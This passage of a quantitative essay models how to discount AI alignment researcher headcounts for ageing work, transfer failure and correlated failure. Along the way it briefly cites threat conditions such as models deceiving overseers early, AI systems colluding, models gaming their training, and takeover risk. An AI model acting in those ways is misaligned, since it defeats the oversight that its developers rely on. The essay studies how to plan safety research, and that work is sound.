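Counting by capability avoids this. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an estimator could count every seven points, or six months of progress, as a generation. That roughly matches the step from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, which took six months and added 6.5 points. Epoch changed how it calculates the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the scores should all come from the same edition. This measure isn't perfect either, because a developer can replace the training data that a safety fix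 depended on without making the model more capable.

How often the lead changes is a worse guide. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top of Epoch's index since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. But a dataset that Anthropic uses ages when Anthropic trains a new model, not when Google overtakes OpenAI.

The other input is a forecast date. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expected full-blown superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Counting from December 2026, that leaves about 18 to 30 months. His forecast is one person's opinion, and the target system could arrive well before superintelligence, so these values of G are on the high side for anyone who shares his view:

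| What counts as a generation | Typical length | G if 18 months remain | G if 30 months remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new leader on Epoch's index | 7 weeks | 11 | 19 |
| A new release of a company's top model | 2.5 months | 7 | 12 |
| Seven points on Epoch's index | 6 months | 3 | 5 |
| A new whole number, as from GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 13 months | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Any of these generation lengths can give a sensible answer if δ is the loss over that same length. A loss of 5.4% every six months is equivalent to a loss of 2.3% every two and a half months, and both leave 0.76 after 30 months. Someone who estimates 5.4% for a six-month generation but applies it to each of the 12 releases in that period gets 0.51 instead. The calculations below use six-month generations, so four generations take two years.

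### What shorter timelines change

If the target system is closer, today's work has less time to become obsolete, but people whose techniques fail also have less time to retrain, which lowers R. The next example combines both effects. It assumes that any technique that fails does so halfway to the target system. Its values of R come from the earlier retraining example, in which half of the researchers move to relevant work and spend six months retraining. Skills add 0.06 to R if 12 months remain after a failure, but nothing if only six remain, because retraining takes all six. Tools and institutional knowledge add 0.19 in both cases.

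| | Target in 24 months | Target in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Generations, G | 4 | 2 |
| Gradual survival, h, at δ = 5.4% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Months left after a failure | 12 | 6 |
| Retained share, R (skills + the rest) | 0.06 + 0.19 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.19 = 0.19 |
| Weight at p = 0.25 and a = 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Here the shorter timeline raises the weight, because ageing would reduce it by more than the lost chance to retrain does. When ageing is slow and the risk of failure is high, the shorter timeline lowers the weight. At δ = 1% and p = 0.5, with the same two values of R, the weight falls from 0.60 to 0.58.

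Both examples keep p fixed, although fewer generations could mean fewer chances for something to break. If each of four generations carries the same risk and the total risk is 25%, the chance of a breakdown in the first two is 13%. With p = 0.13 and R still at 0.19, the weight for the shorter timeline rises to 0.80. Someone who expects techniques to fail at a certain level of capability has no reason to lower p if the target system is just as capable but arrives sooner.

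The reason the timeline is short also matters. If developers are fewer steps from the target system than people thought, G falls. If they are taking the same steps faster, G stays the same and today's work loses just as much value, but researchers have less time to retrain. In that second case, an estimator who divides the shorter deadline by the old six-month generation length will get a G that is too low.

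### Turning a cumulative chance into a chance per generation

The non-transfer probability, p, covers the whole period up to the target system. To spread it evenly over G generations, an estimator needs the chance of breakdown in each one, b, that adds up to the same total risk:

b = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/G)

With p = 0.25 and five generations, b = 1 − 0.75^0.2 = 5.6%. The techniques then have a 94.4% chance of getting through each generation and a 75% chance of getting through all five.

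It is easy to apply the 25% to every generation by mistake. The chance that the techniques survive all five generations then drops from 0.75 to 0.75⁵ = 0.24, which means they will probably fail. With R = 0.4 and no ageing, 100 researchers count for 54 instead of 85. Christiano's 20–30% is especially easy to misread this way, because a reader who sees it without its deadline could take it for a risk that applies to each new model.

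The opposite mistake is to enter the risk per generation as p. A 10% risk in each of five generations is a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, so entering 10% makes the same 100 researchers count for 94 instead of 75. Asking advisers for the chance that the techniques still work on the target system avoids both mistakes and removes the need to calculate b.

A rate per generation helps in updating p as new models come out. If the risk is spread evenly over the five generations and the first two pass without a breakdown, the remaining risk falls from 25% to 16%. But the risk may be uneven. Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and several of the researchers Transformer interviewed also expect the hardest problems at that stage. If the risk is 1% in each of the first four generations and 22% in the fifth, the total is still 25%, but after two generations without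 a breakdown the remaining risk is 24%. In that case, a run of successful releases gives little reason to lower p.

R also depends on timing. Two people can agree that p is 0.25 but need different values of R because one expects a breakdown next year and the other expects it just before the target system arrives.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

Estimators who can't decide how fast work ages may be tempted to average the rates they find plausible. Suppose δ is equally likely to be 5% or 60%, and the target system is five generations away. The average rate is 32.5%, which leaves 0.675⁵ = 0.14 of the value. But neither rate would leave that much or that little:

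| Loss per generation | Value left after five generations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.01 |
| Average of the two outcomes | 0.39 |

The expected value is 0.39, nearly three times the value calculated from the average rate. Most of the expected value comes from the slow case, because once the work has lost almost all its value, a faster rate of loss can't reduce it much further.

Economists face this problem when the discount rate is uncertain. Penn State's course material *Uncertainty Lowers the Discount Rate* gives an example with interest rates of 1% and 7%. A payment of $1,000 due in a century is worth $369.71 today at 1% and $1.15 at 7%. The average of these two values is $185.43, but discounting at the average rate of 4% gives $19.80.

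The general result comes from *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998), which deals with projects whose effects last for centuries, such as measures against climate change. An estimator should average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today under each possible rate), not the rates. Weitzman shows that the single rate equivalent to this average is a weighted average of the possible rates. Each rate's weight is its probability multiplied by its discount factor, so high rates lose influence as time passes, and in the long run the equivalent rate approaches the lowest possible rate.

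The same thing happens within a few generations in the example. In the first generation, the expected loss is 32.5%. By the end of the fifth, 99% of the expected value that remains comes from the case in which work ages slowly, and the sixth generation takes only 5.7% of it. The constant rate that would produce the same result therefore depends on how far away the target system is:

| Generations | Expected value left | Equivalent constant loss per generation |
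|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 32.5% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.18 | 8% |

This depends on the uncertainty being persistent. Weitzman assumes that the world settles into one scenario and stays there, or changes very slowly. If each new generation instead had an independent 50% chance of removing 5% of the work's remaining value and a 50% chance of removing 60%, discounting at the average rate would be correct, and the expected value after five generations would be 0.14. Both kinds of uncertainty probably apply to alignment work. People don't know whether a method depends on details that will keep changing, or whether the next release will be a minor update or a complete rebuild. For these two rates, the expected value then lies between 0.14 and 0.39, and is closer to 0.39 if most of the doubt is about the method.

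The calculation also works when nothing is uncertain but a group does a mixture of work. If half of the group's value is in datasets that lose 60% a generation and half is in methods that lose 5%, it keeps 39% of its value after five generations. An estimator who asks for one rate for the whole group will probably be given a figure of about 30% and greatly underestimate the value that remains.

Uncertainty about the forecast date and the risk of breakdown also calls for averaging the results for each possible value, rather than calculating from the average value. At a loss of 30% a generation, if the target system is equally likely to be two or ten generations away, the work keeps an expected 0.26 of its value, compared with 0.12 at the average distance of six. If the chance of breakdown is equally likely to be 1% or 20% in every generation, p, the chance of breakdown over five generations,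 is 36%, whereas averaging the two rates first gives 43%.

### Adding up past work

Someone who wants to know how much useful work the field has built up has to apply a separate h to each past year's work. Economists face the same task when they estimate how much capital a country or company owns, and they use the perpetual inventory method. Each year, they take the previous year's stock, subtract depreciation and add new investment:

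this year's stock = (1 − δ) × last year's stock + this year's work

Bitzer, an economist at the German research institute DIW Berlin, notes that researchers treat the method as the state of the art for research capital, although they have debated it much less than how to measure physical capital. Headcounts are annual, so δ here is a loss per year. A loss of 5.4% every six months is 10.5% a year.

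If the field has always grown at a steady rate, g, nobody needs to know its full history. With N people working this year, there were N/(1 + g) last year, and a share 1 − δ of their work remains. The year before adds N × ((1 − δ)/(1 + g))², and so on. The whole series adds up to

stock = N × (1 + g) / (g + δ)

Setting δ to zero gives the total without depreciation, N × (1 + g)/g. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of all past work that is still useful:

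share remaining = g / (g + δ)

Growth matters as much as depreciation in this formula. These figures assume that 600 people work in the field now and that their work loses 30% of its value a year:

| Yearly growth | Person-years so far | Person-years after depreciation | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3,460 | 1,420 | 41% |
| 5% | 12,600 | 1,800 | 14% |

The 21% annual growth rate is McAleese's estimate for technical safety research. At that rate, the past three years account for 44% of all the work ever done, so most of the remaining value is in recent work that has had little time to become obsolete. At 5% growth, they would account for only 14%. Even if most research from 2015 is obsolete, most alignment research ever done may not be, because so few people were working in 2015.

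The formula assumes that the field has always been growing, which matters little if growth is fast but a lot if it is slow. If the field began 25 years ago and has grown by 5% a year since, 20% of its work remains, but the formula gives 14% because it includes early researchers who never existed. At 21% growth, the share is about 41% either way. McAleese's growth rate is probably too low, and a higher rate would raise the share, to 57% at 40% growth.

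Some statisticians also take half a year's depreciation off new work, because people do that work throughout the year instead of all at the end. With a 30% loss, this lowers the stock by 15%, from 1,420 to about 1,210 person-years. Either convention is fine as long as an estimator uses the same one for every group.

The stock will keep losing value until the target system is built. After two more years at a 30% yearly loss, 49% of today's 1,420 person-years would remain, or about 700. If the field kept growing by 21% a year, the total stock would by then be about 2,080 person-years, two-thirds of it from work not yet done. So a high depreciation rate reduces a growing field's future stock less than it reduces the value of its past work.

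CAIS's 20% discount for later research is no substitute for δ here either, although it would give a plausible-looking 51% remaining.

### What economists find for business research

Nobody has measured how fast alignment work loses value, and a rate borrowed from business research would not be a reliable substitute. Economists have tried to measure that rate for decades, but Hall notes in *Measuring the Returns to R&D* that most earlier studies assumed 15% a year, even though the true rate varies and responds to competition.

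The difficulty is that companies rarely sell their research, so there is no market price to watch as it ages. Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, infer the rate from how much companies choose to spend. Their model assumes that a company picks the research budget, X, that maximises

−X + Σ sales × I(X) × (1 − δ)^j / (1 + r)^(j + k)

The company pays for the research now, and the research starts to add to profit after a delay of k years, which Li and Hall set at two. I(X), the extra profit per dollar of sales, rises with the research budget but levels off, as each additional dollar adds less than the one before. In each later year, j, the contribution shrinks by δ as the research gives the company less of an advantage. The company also discounts future profit at its cost of capital, r.

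A company should spend less on research that goes out of date quickly, because such research earns profits for fewer years. Li and Hall work backwards from actual spending and output in ten American industries from 1987 to 2007 to estimate the depreciation rate that best explains the spending as a profitable choice.

The results vary widely. The last two columns below apply five of their rates to alignment work purely as an illustration, with a target system two years away and a field growing by 21% a year:

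| Industry | Yearly loss estimated by Li and Hall | Gradual survival over two years | Share of past work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 11.2% | 0.79 | 65% |
| Semiconductors | 22.6% | 0.60 | 48% |
| Software | 30.8% | 0.48 | 41% |
| Computer system design | 48.9% | 0.26 | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 73.3% | 0.07 | 22% |

The discount would depend heavily on which industry's rate is used. The assumed 5.4% per generation is close to the rate for pharmaceuticals. With the rate for software, the 100 researchers who counted for 68 at h = 0.8 would count for 41.

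These estimates are uncertain because they depend on an assumption about how profitable research is. Li and Hall use 8.9%, the average return on all assets of non-financial companies. When they instead assume 1% for motor vehicles, reasoning that the industry was losing money, the depreciation rate falls from 73.3% to 11.9%. A sensitivity check in the same paper gives 27.7% for motor vehicles and 40.0% for software, though it apparently uses the same assumptions as the main estimates. Estimates from other methods vary even more. In Li and Hall's survey of earlier work, one study puts the loss in pharmaceuticals at 88–100% a year, and two methods that Hall applied to the same firms give 15% and −11% for drugs and medical instruments. The negative figure would mean that research gains value as it ages.

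The main problem with these rates, which better data wouldn't solve, is that they measure how quickly a company stops profiting from its research. When a rival copies an invention, the inventor's profit falls, even though the invention still works as well and more people use it. Li and Hall deliberately leave out such benefits to others because they want to measure what research is worth to the firm that paid for it. Those benefits may be the main point of safety work. Suppose Anthropic published a cheap way to stop models from deceiving their users and every competitor adopted it. Anthropic would lose any commercial advantage from the method within months, but the world would be safer than if Anthropic had kept it secret.

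That suggests business rates are too high for alignment, but they could also be too low. A company can keep earning money from preference tuning that makes its chatbot pleasant long after the tuning has stopped making the most capable models safer. The private rate would then show almost no loss. So business rates don't provide even a reliable upper or lower limit for δ.

They are more useful as evidence about why research loses value. Li and Hall find that depreciation in software fell between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, and they link this to the stable platform that Windows and Intel processors gave programmers. Alignment methods might likewise lose value slowly while developers keep training models in much the same way, and faster when developers change their training methods. An estimator who expects such a change should use a higher δ for the generation in which it occurs, instead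 of raising δ for every generation. If the loss is 5.4% in each of three generations and 40% in a fourth, h is 0.946³ × 0.6 = 0.51.

Li and Hall cite other research in which organisational capital, roughly a company's ways of working, depreciates much more slowly than research does. This supports a lower δ for a team's institutional knowledge than for its techniques, although that research uses companies' sales and administrative spending as a proxy for investment in organisation. American national accounts also count failed research projects as capital, on the principle that failures produce useful knowledge too. Under that principle, abandoned alignment methods would stay in the stock of past work and depreciate like the rest, instead of being removed when they fail.

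## Allowing for higher stakes and for failures that all researchers share

An hour of work is unlikely to be equally valuable whether or not today's techniques carry over, but the weight so far assumes that it is. An hour of work that still applies could matter far more if preference tuning fails on the target system, because developers may avoid a catastrophe without much more help if it works. An estimator can allow for this with v, the value of an hour of work where the techniques fail, relative to its value where they hold.

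The hour should be an hour of the reference researcher's work, because that work carries over in both scenarios. An hour of tuning work loses value in a breakdown, and R already accounts for that loss.

| Scenario | Probability | Reference researcher's hour | Group member's hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques hold | 1 − p | 1 | 1 |
| Techniques fail | p | v | vR |

The weight is the group member's expected value divided by the reference researcher's. With a and h at 1, this is

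w = (1 − p + pvR) / (1 − p + pv) = 1 − p*(1 − R)

where

p* = pv / (1 − p + pv)

The discount therefore keeps its old form, with p* in place of p. For 100 researchers with p = 0.25 and R = 0.4:

| v | p* | Discount | Effective headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 91 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 85 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 70 |

An estimator with p* = 0.5 still thinks the chance of a breakdown is 25%, so reporting p* as a forecast would be wrong. Since p* can't exceed 1, the weight never falls below R, however high the stakes.

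### Whether a breakdown makes effort more valuable

If an hour of work removes the same fraction of the risk in every scenario, p* is the share of the total risk that comes from scenarios where the techniques fail. Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* that his overall probability of an AI takeover is similar to his probability that existing methods will break down, though he calls this a bit of a coincidence. If both are 25% and 60% of breakdowns would lead to a takeover, breakdowns account for 15 of the 25 percentage points of takeover risk, and p* is 0.6. If only 40% would, p* is 0.4. With R = 0.4, the weight is 0.64 in the first case and 0.76 in the second.

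Christiano cautions against setting v too high because developers could lose control of AI by applying workable methods badly. He told a reader that he didn't expect things to be easy even where existing methods could work, and that by default a technical person should try to reduce the risk in those scenarios. He considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. With p = 0.25, v should be below 1 only if more than 75% of the risk lies in scenarios where existing methods could work. If that share were 60%, v would still be 2.

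The size of the risk isn't enough to settle v, because effort may do little to reduce it. *Different senses of alignment by default* ranks views of alignment from guaranteed to nearly impossible and argues that effort matters most in between, in what it calls "affectable worlds". It multiplies the probability of a scenario by the value of an intervention there and by its tractability. The factor v combines the value and the tractability. In the next table, which uses assumed probabilities, an hour of the reference researcher's work is worth 1 in the two middle rows and nothing in the others:

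| Scenario | Someone who expects breakdowns to be fixable | Someone who expects them to be hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Methods hold without extra effort | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Methods hold only with extra effort | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Methods fail but a replacement is possible | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Methods fail and nothing would work in time | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| p* | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.35 = 0.14 |

Both people think p is 0.25, but one should use v = 3 and the other v = 0.5 because they disagree about the chance of changing the outcome.

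Christiano's account of a breakdown supports both columns. He expects developers to gain months or years, not decades, to find another approach. Immediate threats would take up most of people's attention, and conceptual research by AI systems might still be poor. These conditions make the situation look hopeless for anyone who starts then. But Christiano concludes that people should do much of the thinking in advance, so an hour spent on a replacement today could be worth more for the same reasons. For tuning work, which wouldn't produce a replacement, R already reflects the difference.

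*Success without dignity* argues that we have a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. It also argues that we are in a situation where things could go many different ways and extra effort is most valuable. That is a reason to put more probability in the two middle rows, but it doesn't determine how to divide that probability between them.

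v also depends on how much success would be worth. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* separates how likely a scenario is from how much good people can do in it. Its two contributors estimate that a future without takeover is worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 as it is if this happens in 2027. If techniques always failed on the short timeline and always held on the long one, v would be divided by these ratios. A v of 3 would fall to 2.3 or 1.9, and p* would fall from 0.50 to 0.44 or 0.39. That is an extreme case, and the note describes itself as rough and some of its inputs as "illegible guesses", so the adjustment is probably smaller than the uncertainty about tractability.

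### When one breakdown defeats everyone

Averages also hide how many people would be doing useful work in each scenario. Take 600 researchers who all depend on the same methods, with p = 0.25 and R = 0.1, a lower retained share than before. Their average effective headcount is

0.75 × 600 + 0.25 × 60 = 465

There will never be 465. Either the methods hold and the field has 600 useful researchers, or they fail and it has 60.

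If each researcher used a different method and the methods failed independently, the average would still be 465, but the actual number would nearly always be between 445 and 485, so the average would be a good estimate of the outcome. The weight per researcher is 0.775 in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which case applies.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much correlated failure can matter for safety. When ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and any one that works is enough, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

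They then assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as early deception by the model, sudden jumps in capability, and collusion between AI systems. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven. Two related techniques, replacing human judges with AI judges and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, are vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion. All three rely on similar training and on tasks being easier to evaluate than to do. Representation engineering, which alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to only two.

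Dung and Mai stress that their assessment is exploratory. They record whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely it is to do so, so their table can't be used to calculate a correlation. Some entries are also debatable. They mark iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, although they warn in the text that it may be prone to both. But the similarity between the three feedback techniques is hard to dispute, and Christiano also expects methods of the same kind to fail together. An estimator should treat people who tune models on human judgements and people who tune them on AI judgements as one group whose work would fail together.

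### The headcount that gives the right value for one more researcher

Shared failure matters for neglectedness because an extra person usually adds more to a small field than to a large one. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt models a problem of unknown difficulty by assuming that a little extra work has a k/z chance of solving it, where z is all the work so far and k is a constant. This assumption fits a problem where nobody knows even roughly how much work is needed, so each doubling of total work has about the same chance of success. The total benefit therefore grows with the logarithm of z.

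A headcount can stand in for z if the field has grown at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt shows that total spending is then a fixed multiple of this year's spending, and total person-years are likewise a fixed multiple of the current number of people. With N effective researchers, one more reference researcher adds k/N, where k now includes that multiple.

If the techniques hold, she adds k/600. If they fail, she adds k/60, which is ten times as much, because her work carries over and most of her colleagues' work doesn't. Her expected value is

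0.75 × k/600 + 0.25 × k/60 = k/185

The headcount that gives the right answer is therefore 185. This is the harmonic mean, which comes from averaging the reciprocals of the possible headcounts and then taking the reciprocal of the result. In general,

H = N / (1 − p + p/R)

Using 465 instead would understate the value of one more reference researcher by a factor of 2.5. The scenario in which the shared methods fail has only a 25% chance but accounts for about 77% of her expected value.

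The result is different for one more member of the existing group. If the techniques hold, he adds k/600. If they fail, he counts for only 0.1, but he joins a field of 60, so he adds 0.1 × k/60, which is also k/600. Under logarithmic returns, doubt about transfer therefore leaves his absolute value unchanged, because failure would shrink his contribution and the field by the same factor. He still counts for only 185/600, or 0.31, of a reference researcher.

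The harmonic mean makes R far more important than it seemed before:

| R | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 458 | 104 |
| 0.1 | 465 | 185 |
| 0.2 | 480 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 510 | 436 |

Raising R from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 15 researchers to the plain average and 115 to the harmonic mean. Anyone using the harmonic mean should therefore put more work into estimating how much survives a breakdown, especially if it might be very little. At R = 0, the formula gives a headcount of zero and makes one more researcher infinitely valuable, because it assumes logarithmic returns, which can't hold for a field with nobody in it.

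### How far to trust logarithmic returns

Some evidence from other fields supports the logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt notes that American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate even though spending on drug research has grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in the number of first-rate scientific discoveries. If returns are logarithmic, exponentially growing effort should produce results at a constant rate, although the rate of drug approvals may have stayed flat for other reasons too.

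Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start and end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Alignment is a new field, and losing most of its methods would make it newer still.

The square root belongs to a wider family of curves in which one more researcher adds value in proportion to 1/N^η. A larger η means that returns diminish faster, and η = 1 gives the logarithmic rule. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy, a large funder, used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to money spent through the charity evaluator GiveWell. Applied to the same 600 researchers, these curves give:

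| Returns | η | Headcount that gives the right value for one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 185 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 253 |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 model for GiveWell | 0.375 | 273 |

The answer changes by less than half, and even the highest figure is well below 465. So the case against the plain average only requires returns to diminish at a roughly logarithmic rate.

Returns may not diminish at all, however. A reader of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* suggested that each doubling of the field's quality-adjusted effort might cut the remaining risk by perhaps 5–10%. On that assumption, a fall from 600 useful researchers to 60 (3.3 halvings) would leave the risk 19–42% higher. Another reader replied that nobody can determine exactly how risk changes with effort. He imagined a researcher a hundred times better than anyone else who couldn't make AI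 safe alone but could with an organisation's support. If a replacement method needs a team of 100 and only 60 useful people remain, one more adds almost nothing. The harmonic mean would then greatly exaggerate the value of recruiting one person, though not necessarily of recruiting 40.

### When the plain average is right

The plain average, 465, is still the right figure for estimating how many person-years of work will carry over, because every useful year counts the same in that total. It is also right if the benefit of research is proportional to the number of useful researchers.

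*1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* explains the same choice for charities. In one of its examples, a programme with a fixed cost is equally likely to produce 1 or 10 years of healthy life. A donor who wants to know how much health the money will buy should use the plain average, 5.5 years. Averaging the cost per year of healthy life and inverting the result gives the harmonic mean, 1.8 years, which is far too low for that purpose. With headcounts, the harmonic mean is right only for estimating something that depends on 1/N, such as the value of one more researcher.

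The choice between the plain average and the harmonic mean hardly matters if the researchers who share a failure are a small part of the field. In McAleese's count, 82 of about 600 FTEs work on the safety of language models. If only they are exposed to the failure, with the same p and R, the field has 600 useful researchers if the failure doesn't happen and 526 if it does. The plain average is 582 and the harmonic mean is 580.

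### Counting scarcity once

It is tempting to use both p* and the harmonic mean, and this can count one reason twice. An adviser may say that an hour of work is worth ten times as much after a breakdown because so few people would still be doing anything useful. Entering v = 10 for the 600 researchers gives p* = 0.77 and a weight of

1 − 0.77 × 0.9 = 0.31

The effective headcount is then 185, exactly the harmonic mean. The two match because, under logarithmic returns, a tenfold fall in the number of useful researchers makes an additional one ten times as valuable, so the harmonic mean is the same as a stakes-weighted average with v = 1/R. Also using p* = 0.77 in the harmonic formula would count scarcity twice and give a headcount of 76.

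Comparisons of how much good people can do in different scenarios often include the effect of scarcity without quantifying it separately. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that longer timelines will offer fewer great opportunities, partly because governments and philanthropists will have put more resources into the problem. An estimator who takes a value for v from such an argument shouldn't also use the harmonic mean.

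An estimator can separate the two by asking an adviser, "If the same number of people were doing useful work in both scenarios, how many times as much would an hour be worth where the techniques fail as where they hold?" An answer above 1 reflects higher risk or better opportunities, not scarcity, so the estimator can safely use it with the harmonic mean. If the answer is 3, p* is 0.5 and the headcount is 600 / (0.5 + 0.5/0.1) = 109. The average hour is also worth 1.5 times as much as it would be if the techniques were certain to hold, so one more reference researcher adds 1.5k/109, about 2.5 times the original k/185.

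### Groups that fail in different scenarios

So far, we have assumed that everyone's methods fail together. Now suppose that 30 of the 600 researchers use methods that fail independently of everyone else's. Their methods have a 50% chance of failing, compared with 25% for the other researchers' methods, and R is 0.1 for both groups.

| Whose methods fail | Probability | Effective headcount |
|---|---|---|
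| Nobody's | 0.375 | 600 |
| Only the small group's | 0.375 | 573 |
| Only the large group's | 0.125 | 87 |
| Both groups' | 0.125 | 60 |

Under logarithmic returns, adding one member to the small group is worth 1.43 times as much as adding one to the large group, although the ordinary weights, 0.55 for the small group and 0.775 for the large one, give a ratio of only 0.71. Most of the value of adding to the small group comes from the row where only the large group's methods fail, because the small group's researchers then keep their full value in a field that has shrunk to 87.

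To find such a weight, an estimator takes what the new person would count for in each scenario, divides it by the headcount in that scenario, multiplies by the scenario's probability and adds the results. Dividing that sum by the reference researcher's gives 0.49 for the small group and 0.34 for the large one. These weights suit decisions about whom to recruit next, but an estimator can't simply multiply them by the number of people in each group, because the value of one more person changes as the groups grow.

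How the failures are linked can matter more than how likely they are:

| Small group's methods | Value relative to the large group, by ordinary weights | Value of one more member, relative to the large group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of failing, including whenever the large group's fail | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 50% chance of failing, independently | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 90% chance of failing, independently | 0.25 | 0.53 |

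This supports Dung and Mai's claim that research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the leading ones, even if they fail more often. But if the small group has a 90% chance of failure, independence roughly doubles its relative value and still leaves it below the large group's. The advantage also shrinks as the group grows. If the independent group with a 50% chance of failing had 100 of the 600 researchers instead of 30, one more member would be worth only 1.05 times as much as one more member of the large group.

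ARC is a small group pursuing a long shot for this reason. It wants to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour and use those explanations to train models better. Christiano says its methods would probably work even if very capable models always gamed their training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and guesses that its work over the next few years might cut a 20% risk to 19.6%. He is assessing his own project, but that reduction would be a lot for a small organisation, and more than the 90% row suggests. The calculation assumes that every useful researcher adds to one common effort, whereas Christiano thinks success at ARC could transform the whole problem.

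Independent methods also have to be usable. Dung and Mai find that the techniques with the fewest weaknesses tend to reduce performance the most. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, avoids most of the conditions that threaten RLHF, but they expect it to be substantially less capable for the foreseeable future. If companies wouldn't accept that loss, the method would count as failing under the wording of p suggested earlier, which requires competitive work. An estimator who rewards a group for independence should first raise the group's p to allow for the chance that companies won't use its method.

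A set of approaches can be diverse even if researchers agree about which is most promising. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises plans in which every step has to work, and lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be 43%. Three independent plans that each had a 50% chance of working would do better, with an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. Researchers could agree on all these probabilities and still divide their work between the three plans.

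*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) makes a related argument about searches in general. When people share better information, each can make better choices, but too many may choose the same leading candidate. The paper suggests that they keep sharing information but reserve some capacity for less popular hypotheses. It also warns that AI agents that use the same model or memory may give recommendations that are individually better but highly correlated. As more alignment researchers rely on such agents, groups that look independent may start to make the same mistakes, so an estimator should ask what tools they use before treating them as independent.

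## A worked estimate of effective headcount

This estimate covers the 600 dedicated safety researchers in McAleese's count and 1,000 staff who do preference tuning and reliability work, called tuning staff below. The 1,000 is an assumption. It is twice Arb Research's minimum of 500 for post-training teams, which leaves room for reliability engineers elsewhere. The estimate also assumes that nobody belongs to both groups.

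The dedicated researchers get an assumed aim of 0.8, because some of their topics bear on catastrophic failure only indirectly. The tuning staff get 0.3, the average of the two advisers' answers in the earlier example of trading hours. Gradual survival is 0.8 for both groups, which is what remains after four generations that each remove 5.4%. If nothing ever broke down, the groups would count for

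600 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 384 (dedicated researchers)

1,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 240 (tuning staff)

The last step multiplies both figures by 1 − d, where d = p(1 − R). The three sets of beliefs in this table are assumptions too:

| Beliefs | p | R | 1 − d | Dedicated researchers | Tuning staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 369 | 230 | 599 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 326 | 204 | 530 |
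| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 73 | 46 | 119 |

These are plain averages, without the corrections for higher stakes or for failures that everyone shares.

Spread evenly over four generations, a p of 0.9 implies a 44% chance of breakdown at each step, compared with 7% for the middle beliefs and under 3% for the optimist, so it's worth checking that an adviser who offers 0.9 means it. Someone who expects the next two generations to go smoothly can hold a p of 0.9 only by putting nearly all the risk in the two after that.

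### What moves the totals

The optimist's and middle estimator's values of p differ by a factor of 2.5, but their totals differ by only 11%. The pessimist's total is 78% below the middle one, mostly because of the difference in p. Starting from the middle total of 530, raising p alone from 0.25 to 0.9 would lower the total to 287, while lowering R alone from 0.4 to 0.1 would lower it only to 484.

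For the tuning staff, aim again matters far more than transfer. It removes 700 of the 1,000 people before anything else happens. Ageing then removes 60, and the middle discount removes 36. Changing one input at a time in the middle case shows the same thing:

| Input for tuning staff | Middle value | Lower total | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 102 (if 500) | 408 (if 2,000) |
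| Aim, a | 0.3 | 102 (if 0.15) | 408 (if 0.6) |
| Gradual survival, h | 0.8 | 153 (if 0.6) | 242 (if 0.95) |
| Non-transfer probability, p | 0.25 | 168 (if 0.5) | 226 (if 0.1) |
| Retained share, R | 0.4 | 186 (if 0.1) | 222 (if 0.7) |

The total is proportional to aim, so halving aim halves the total. Doubling p from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the total by only 18%, and p would have to reach 0.96 to halve it. An estimator with limited time should therefore find out how many people tune models and what an hour of their work is worth before arguing about whether RLHF will scale.

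That advice changes for a pessimist, whose total depends heavily on R. At p = 0.9, raising R from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 168 to the combined total, taking it from 119 to 287. In the middle case, raising R from 0.4 to 0.7 adds only 47.

### When the discount separates the two groups

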